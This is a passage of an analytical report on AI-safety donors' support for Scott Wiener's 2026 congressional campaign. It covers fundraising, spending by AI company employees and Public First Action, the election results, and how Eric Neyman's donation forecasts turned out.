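Small donations have the worst tradeoff, because a $10 gift to a Democrat still reveals the donor's party but does almost nothing for the candidate. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* relays reports from people in AI governance that some donors had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs with tiny gifts. Neyman thought a $250 donation was not worth the risk for most AI safety researchers who had not recently given to Democrats. Stein-Perlman suggested giving either nothing or more than $1,000.

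*Considerations around career costs of political donations* is stricter. It advises anyone who is seriously considering a policy career, and is open to working for a Republican administration, to make no political donations unless they would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and do not want a political appointment. Donors who want privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that can do some political work and generally doesn't have to name its donors, but the post describes this as far less effective.

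Some green card holders told Neyman they feared that donating would cause trouble with their immigration status. He estimated a 1–2% chance that donating to Democrats would keep someone from becoming a citizen, mostly in scenarios where the United States became much more like a dictatorship. That is a serious personal risk for a gain of about 0.05 percentage points in Wiener's chance of winning. Neyman later added that donation records can expose personal information, though he expected this to matter to very few people.

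### Later support and criticism

In December 2025 Neyman called Wiener's campaign the second-best donation opportunity after Bores's, and he repeated this in April 2026. By then he still recommended giving Wiener the full $7,000 but advised giving Bores only $3,500, because the other $3,500 could no longer help Bores in the primary. He had also become less optimistic about campaign spending, and now expected $3,500 to gain Bores about five votes instead of twelve, partly because so much other money had entered the race. He published no new vote estimate for Wiener.

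Some donors went further than Neyman had asked. One long-standing effective altruist decided to make political donations their main form of giving. Ordinary donors' money is unusually useful to candidates because most charitable money cannot legally go to them and the very rich face the same contribution cap as everyone else. This donor had also given to Carrick Flynn, a researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with heavy support from effective altruists. Flynn received about half as many votes as the winner, and the donor concluded that a candidate should already have won local office, as Wiener has.

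Flynn's defeat led others to reject this kind of politics. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argues that effective altruists would do no good, and perhaps some harm, by seeking elected office as a movement, and should try to influence existing politicians instead. This objection has less force against Wiener, an established legislator from outside the movement. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, raises a concern that applies more to him: AI safety is starting to look like a left-wing cause and needs champions in both parties. It accepts endorsements based on AI safety but asks advocates to keep quiet about unrelated issues, such as San Francisco housing. Neyman had praised Wiener's housing record at length. He had also said a Republican champion could be an excellent donation opportunity, but he knew of none likely to run in 2026.

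Wiener's opponents attacked his support from the AI industry. In April 2026 Saikat Chakrabarti said that the "AI lobby" was backing Wiener as a reward for weakening his own legislation, New India Abroad reported. Chakrabarti complained that SB 53's whistleblower protections were narrow and its fines were only $1 million. Both complaints were accurate, but they don't show that Wiener made a deal, because the governor had vetoed his stronger bill the year before. Connie Chan's spokesperson called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI" after his campaign used Anthropic's Claude to build a chatbot that mocked Chan, according to 48 Hills' *Wiener's racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026). Tim Redmond, who wrote the article, disclosed that his daughter worked for Chan's campaign.

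Chakrabarti was attacking super PAC money, which Neyman had not asked anyone to give. But voters may not distinguish between a company, its employees and a super PAC that wants the industry regulated. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in New York, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) describes him as telling both companies to get lost.

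Neyman's estimate also has a gap related to Chakrabarti's criticism. Neyman compared Wiener with Bores in detail but did not ask how Wiener's actual rivals would act on AI in Congress. Chakrabarti, for example, was promising tighter control of AI than Wiener had achieved. If Chakrabarti or Chan would also have voted for strong safety laws, electing Wiener would have gained less than Neyman assumed. Wiener would still have had the advantage of experience in writing and passing such laws.

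## What the campaign raised, who gave it and how the election ended

Wiener began raising money for a possible run in June 2023 and had collected about $1 million by the end of September 2025, three weeks before he announced. The next quarter, October to December 2025, was his best. The campaign raised $1,754,646, 98.7% of it from individuals, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in California's 11th Congressional District*, a page that compiles campaign finance data. Chakrabarti's campaign raised $820,151 in the same quarter.

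The quarterly total does not show how much arrived on launch day, when Neyman made his appeal. It also includes donations made after 6 November, when Pelosi announced she would retire. Her decision turned a challenge to a powerful incumbent into a race for an open seat, which gave donors who had never heard of Neyman a new reason to give.

| Date | Wiener's total | Chan's total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | about $1 million | not yet raising money |
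| 31 December 2025 | $2.78 million | – |
| 31 March 2026 | $3.5 million | $459,000 |
| 13 May 2026 | $3.9 million | $651,000 |
| 30 June 2026 | over $4.4 million | almost $1.1 million |
| 29 October 2026 | $5.7 million | less than half of Wiener's |

In April, Wiener reported raising $3.5 million, 98% of it from individuals and the rest from political committees, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The campaign counted 3,371 donors at that point. Between 2023 and 2025 it received more than 800 contributions of over $3,000 each, totaling at least $2.4 million, most of what it had raised by the end of 2025. Wiener was therefore already relying on large donations like those Neyman asked his readers to make.

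Smaller donors became more important later. Mission Local reported that the campaign counted 5,320 donors by the end of June. In the four days after a confrontation forced Wiener to leave the San Francisco Trans March, 1,070 people gave $127,600, about $119 each. JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi* gives a slightly higher total for the end of June, over $4.5 million, using federal data that go back to January 2023.

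The late October figure comes from *The Astroturf Network’s Choice* by The Phoenix Project, a group critical of Wiener's wealthy backers, but the group took the number from the campaign's page on the FEC website.

### Chakrabarti's fortune and Chan's late surge

Chakrabarti had far more money than Wiener before the primary, and nearly all of it was his own. By the end of March, he had put in $4.8 million and other donors had given him about $360,000. By late May he had contributed almost $10 million and spent at least $8.8 million, Mission Local reported. Much of it paid for television and online advertisements, because few voters knew him. His campaign also paid more than 250 canvassers up to $45 an hour.

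Wiener and Chakrabarti each attacked the other's funding. At a debate on 31 March, Chakrabarti said "crypto billionaires who are Trump donors" were paying for mailers against him. Wiener replied that Chakrabarti had spent more of his own tech and hedge-fund money than everyone else combined, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

Chan only started raising money in November 2025, and by mid-May she had $72,000 left. Pelosi endorsed her about two weeks before the primary. In the seven weeks to 30 June, Chan raised $441,000, more than double her previous total for a reporting period but less than Wiener's $571,000. Two committees linked to Pelosi gave Chan $14,000. Chan's campaign said a fundraiser Pelosi hosted in July raised more than $100,000.

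Gilman and Zhou (2026) reported in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* that Chan then raised more than Wiener from July through September. Wiener was still $3 million ahead in total fundraising, but he had spent the difference, so the two campaigns entered the final weeks with the same amount of hard money.

### What employees of AI companies gave

Federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 list donations to Wiener from 34 Anthropic employees, 17 OpenAI employees and four Google DeepMind employees. Mission Local put the totals at about $200,000, $93,000 and $19,000 respectively, though a graphic in the same article gives $197,000 for Anthropic and $86,000 for OpenAI.

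The three amounts add up to $312,000, or about 7% of the money Wiener had raised by the end of June. Their share of recent money may be higher, because his total includes donations from as early as 2023. If all 55 employees gave after September 2025, they supplied about 9% of what the campaign raised in that period. They gave about $5,700 each on average, so many must have given the $7,000 limit or close to it.

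Neyman's estimate implies that each percentage point added to Wiener's chance of winning cost about $129,000. At that price, $312,000 would have raised his chance by 2.4 points. The wider range based on Dickens's model is 0.5 to 5.7 points. Both figures assume that every dollar was as useful as the first, but the launch-day price overstates the effect of money that came later.

These figures do not measure the effect of Neyman's post, because campaigns report a donor's name, employer and amount but not the reason for the donation. The campaign could use the tag in Neyman's link to identify donors who cared about AI safety, but the public filings do not include it. Some of the 55 employees may have given because of Wiener's record on housing, or because they had followed SB 1047 since 2024. The count also leaves out donors who read the post but worked at a university, a non-profit or another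 company.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who publicly resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, told Mission Local he donated partly because he was worried that no US law makes AI companies report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. Neyman makes a similar case for Wiener, but Turner could easily have reached this view without reading Neyman's post.

Employees of these companies gave more overall to support Bores, whom Neyman had ranked first, than to support Wiener. Anthropic and OpenAI employees donated $340,000 directly to Bores and $293,000 to Wiener. Some also gave large sums to outside groups that supported Bores, Mission Local reported. One Anthropic researcher gave $790,000 to a committee called Dream NYC, and an OpenAI employee gave it $200,000. Two other OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which spent nearly $300,000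 supporting Bores.

### Spending by outside groups

Outside groups helped Wiener before the primary mainly by attacking Chakrabarti. A super PAC called Abundant Future had spent $764,000 against him by late May, and it spent more than $400,000 in the last two weeks of that month. Its donors included the venture capitalist Michael Moritz, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator. A super PAC funded by labor unions had spent $260,000 to help Chan by late May.

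A second super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, worked directly with Wiener's campaign. A 2024 rule change lets super PACs and campaigns plan canvassing together, an exception to the usual ban on coordination. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, reported that the super PAC had spent more than $260,000 supporting Wiener by the end of March, and that it and the campaign were paying some of the same people. Campaign finance experts raised concerns about the arrangement. It also weakens part of the case for hard money, since a candidate can now help direct canvassing funded by unlimited donations.

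AI safety money entered the race through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports candidates who want AI regulation and has several affiliated super PACs. It gave $500,000 to Abundant Future before the primary. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, an article about a different race, noted that Public First had been more open about its support for Wiener.

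Bores was a much higher priority for the group at that stage. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 to the super PAC that spent heavily to support him, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By late June, groups favoring AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on elections nationally, compared with $22 million by groups opposed to strict regulation, according to Transformer's count of federal filings, cited by Fortune (2026).

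On 13 October, three weeks before the general election, the Washington outlet Punchbowl News reported that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, wrote that this might be more than Chan's campaign had raised. The $3 million was also almost ten times what the 55 employees had given Wiener directly by June. Even if a direct dollar is worth five super PAC dollars, the highest estimate, their $312,000 was worth only about $1.6 million of outside spending.

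### Whether the money came from Anthropic

News reports described Public First Action as funded by Anthropic, which provided much of the group's budget but probably not the money spent on Wiener. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

The restriction on the first donation became public in April. Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that Anthropic disclosed it only after being asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, journalists and politicians had widely assumed that the company was paying for election advertising, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them.

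Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first donation was at most a quarter of the total. A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors, so the public can't trace the $3 million to particular people.

Anthropic's donations could still have helped Wiener indirectly. Tax rules bar a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean half or more of its spending. When Anthropic pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections without reaching that limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the affiliated super PAC, Public First, and five employees gave it a combined $2.2 million.

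Chan raised the issue at a debate on the evening the $3 million became public, asking how voters could trust Wiener to regulate AI "with integrity, and not just placate the industry" (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener answered that he was the only candidate who had regulated it.

Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 before any of this money arrived, which supports his answer, but Chan was asking about the future. Anthropic wants stronger federal rules, including powers to slow or block dangerous models. A lawmaker could agree with all of that and still find it hard to oppose the company where its interests differ from the public's.

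### The primary and the general election

Wiener won the 2 June primary with 41% of the vote, ahead of Chan with 30% and Chakrabarti with 18%, according to Mission Local. Wiener finished 23 points ahead of third place, so he would almost certainly have reached the general election without the AI donors. Their money could have helped him in November, by paying for advertisements that made him better known or by leaving the campaign with more to spend.

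Chakrabarti's result shows that money is not a direct measure of votes. He spent at least $8.8 million and lost second place to Chan, who had raised less than a tenth as much. Chan had served on the Board of Supervisors for five years and had the support of labor unions and Pelosi. Chakrabarti had started almost unknown, so his advertising may well have won him many votes, but probably at a high cost per vote.

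The general election looked closer than the primary. Chan and Chakrabarti had together won 48% of the primary vote, and Chakrabarti now backed Chan. He sent her his campaign staff and turned his campaign committee into a political committee to support her. He spent another $1.4 million over the summer on Chan and candidates elsewhere in the country, according to Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF’s left* (2026). The Phoenix Project wrote on 29 October that recent polls pointed to a close result.

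Wiener defeated Chan in the 3 November election, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, and Chan conceded.

Campaign filings show at least $18 million spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). If Wiener's campaign spent roughly the $5.7 million it had raised by late October, outside groups spent about $12 million, or two-thirds of the pro-Wiener total. Public First Action's October money was about a sixth of that total, and the $312,000 from AI company employees was less than 2%.

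### How Neyman's forecasts turned out

Three of the probabilities in Neyman's estimates can now be compared with events.

| Event | Neyman's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi retires | 60% | She announced it on 6 November 2025 |
| Wiener wins if Pelosi retires | 45% | He won |
| Bores wins | 20% | He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher |

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Neyman scored 0.17, which is respectable, but three events are far too few to show whether his probabilities are reliable.

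Neyman may have underestimated Wiener's chances, although one victory isn't enough to show that. If he did, he overestimated how much a donation would help, because money matters most in an even race. If Wiener's true chance after Pelosi's retirement had been 75% instead of 45%, a little extra support would have been about a quarter less useful than Neyman assumed.

In New York, Neyman had correctly named Lasher as the favorite. Bores lost by about five times the 1,000-vote margin in Neyman's model, and closing that gap at Neyman's original cost per vote would have taken about $1.5 million.

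Neyman's less formal predictions about San Francisco were mixed. He correctly predicted that Chakrabarti would pay for most of his own campaign and, in an added note, that Pelosi would probably back Chan. But his original post treated Chakrabarti as Wiener's main known opponent and Chan as only a rumored candidate, and Chan reached the general election. His suspicion about why Wiener entered early also has some support. Mission Local reported that the large crowd at a Chakrabarti event in October 2025 had "spooked" Wiener into running before Pelosi made up her mind.

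### Wiener's plans for AI in Congress

In May 2026 Wiener released a technology platform that began with AI. Mission Local (2026) reported that he proposed making California's AI safety and net neutrality rules national. In *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), his campaign complained that Congress had done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI and promised "common sense guard rails" on its development, along with measures to spread its benefits. Chakrabarti and Chan had also called for regulation, so the candidates differed more over who could be trusted to write the rules than over whether to regulate AI.

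A national version of SB 53 would extend its reporting duties and whistleblower protections nationwide, but it would not restore the stricter requirements of SB 1047. Companies would still set their own safety standards unless Wiener strengthened the bill.

Wiener will enter the House as part of a new Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, according to *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (Pho, 2026). Pho cautioned that Wiener's influence as a first-term member was unclear. In Sacramento, Wiener could introduce a bill and spend two years steering it through the legislature himself, but in Washington he will usually need a committee chair to take up his proposals, and then the Senate and the president to agree.
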